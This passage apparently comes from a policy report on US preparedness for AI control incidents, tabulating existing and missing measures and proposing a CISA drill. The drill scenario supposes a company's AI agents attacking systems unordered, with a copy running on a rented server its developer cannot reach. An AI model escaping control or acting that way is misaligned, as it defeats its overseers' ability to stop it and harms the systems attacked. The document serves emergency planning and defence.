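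The objection is much stronger against measures that would help only in the extreme case, such as software for hunting rogue AIs. Agencies should give these much lower priority than better backups, faster patching and reliable contacts at AI companies. But some preparation specific to AI takes little time, such as RAND's exercise, which took two hours.

### What was in place by December 2026

The government had acted on several of these recommendations by December 2026, mostly through voluntary guidance.

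| Recommendation | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition | The "control incident" in the October Key Practices | A threshold at which a control incident becomes an emergency |
| Incident reporting | California's law, two more state laws due in January 2027, and voluntary federal reports | A federal duty in force that covers AI control incidents |
| An AI emergency unit | The Super Intelligence Force, which works on policy | A unit responsible for responding to a live incident |
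| Regular drills | Advice to developers to hold them, and joint security exercises planned by NSA | Any publicly known federal exercise on a runaway AI that its developer cannot stop |
| Rapid analysis of a model | Testing teams at CAISSI and NSA, and a planned reserve of outside experts | A published procedure for calling on them in a breakout |
| Protection of model weights | Voluntary guidance, and help from NSA for willing companies | A general federal requirement |
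| A detailed response plan | PPD-41 and a draft national plan | A plan written for an attacker that is not a person |
| Targeted shutdown | Developers' and cloud providers' own controls | A clear federal power to order one |

Reporting has improved the most. An official at CAISI or NSA could now learn about a breakout that has hurt nobody, if the developer chooses to report it. What happens after that report arrives has improved much less.

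Congress would have to act to close some of these gaps, but CISA could run a better exercise without new legislation. It could bring back the agencies from its 2024 exercise, add CAISI, more AI developers and a few small cloud companies, and make AI the source of the attack. The exercise could begin with an intrusion of unknown origin. The players would then learn that the attack came from an American company's AI agents, that no person had ordered it, and that one copy was running on a rented server the developer could not reach. They would have one afternoon to decide who should call the server's owner and what to do if the owner refused to turn it off.
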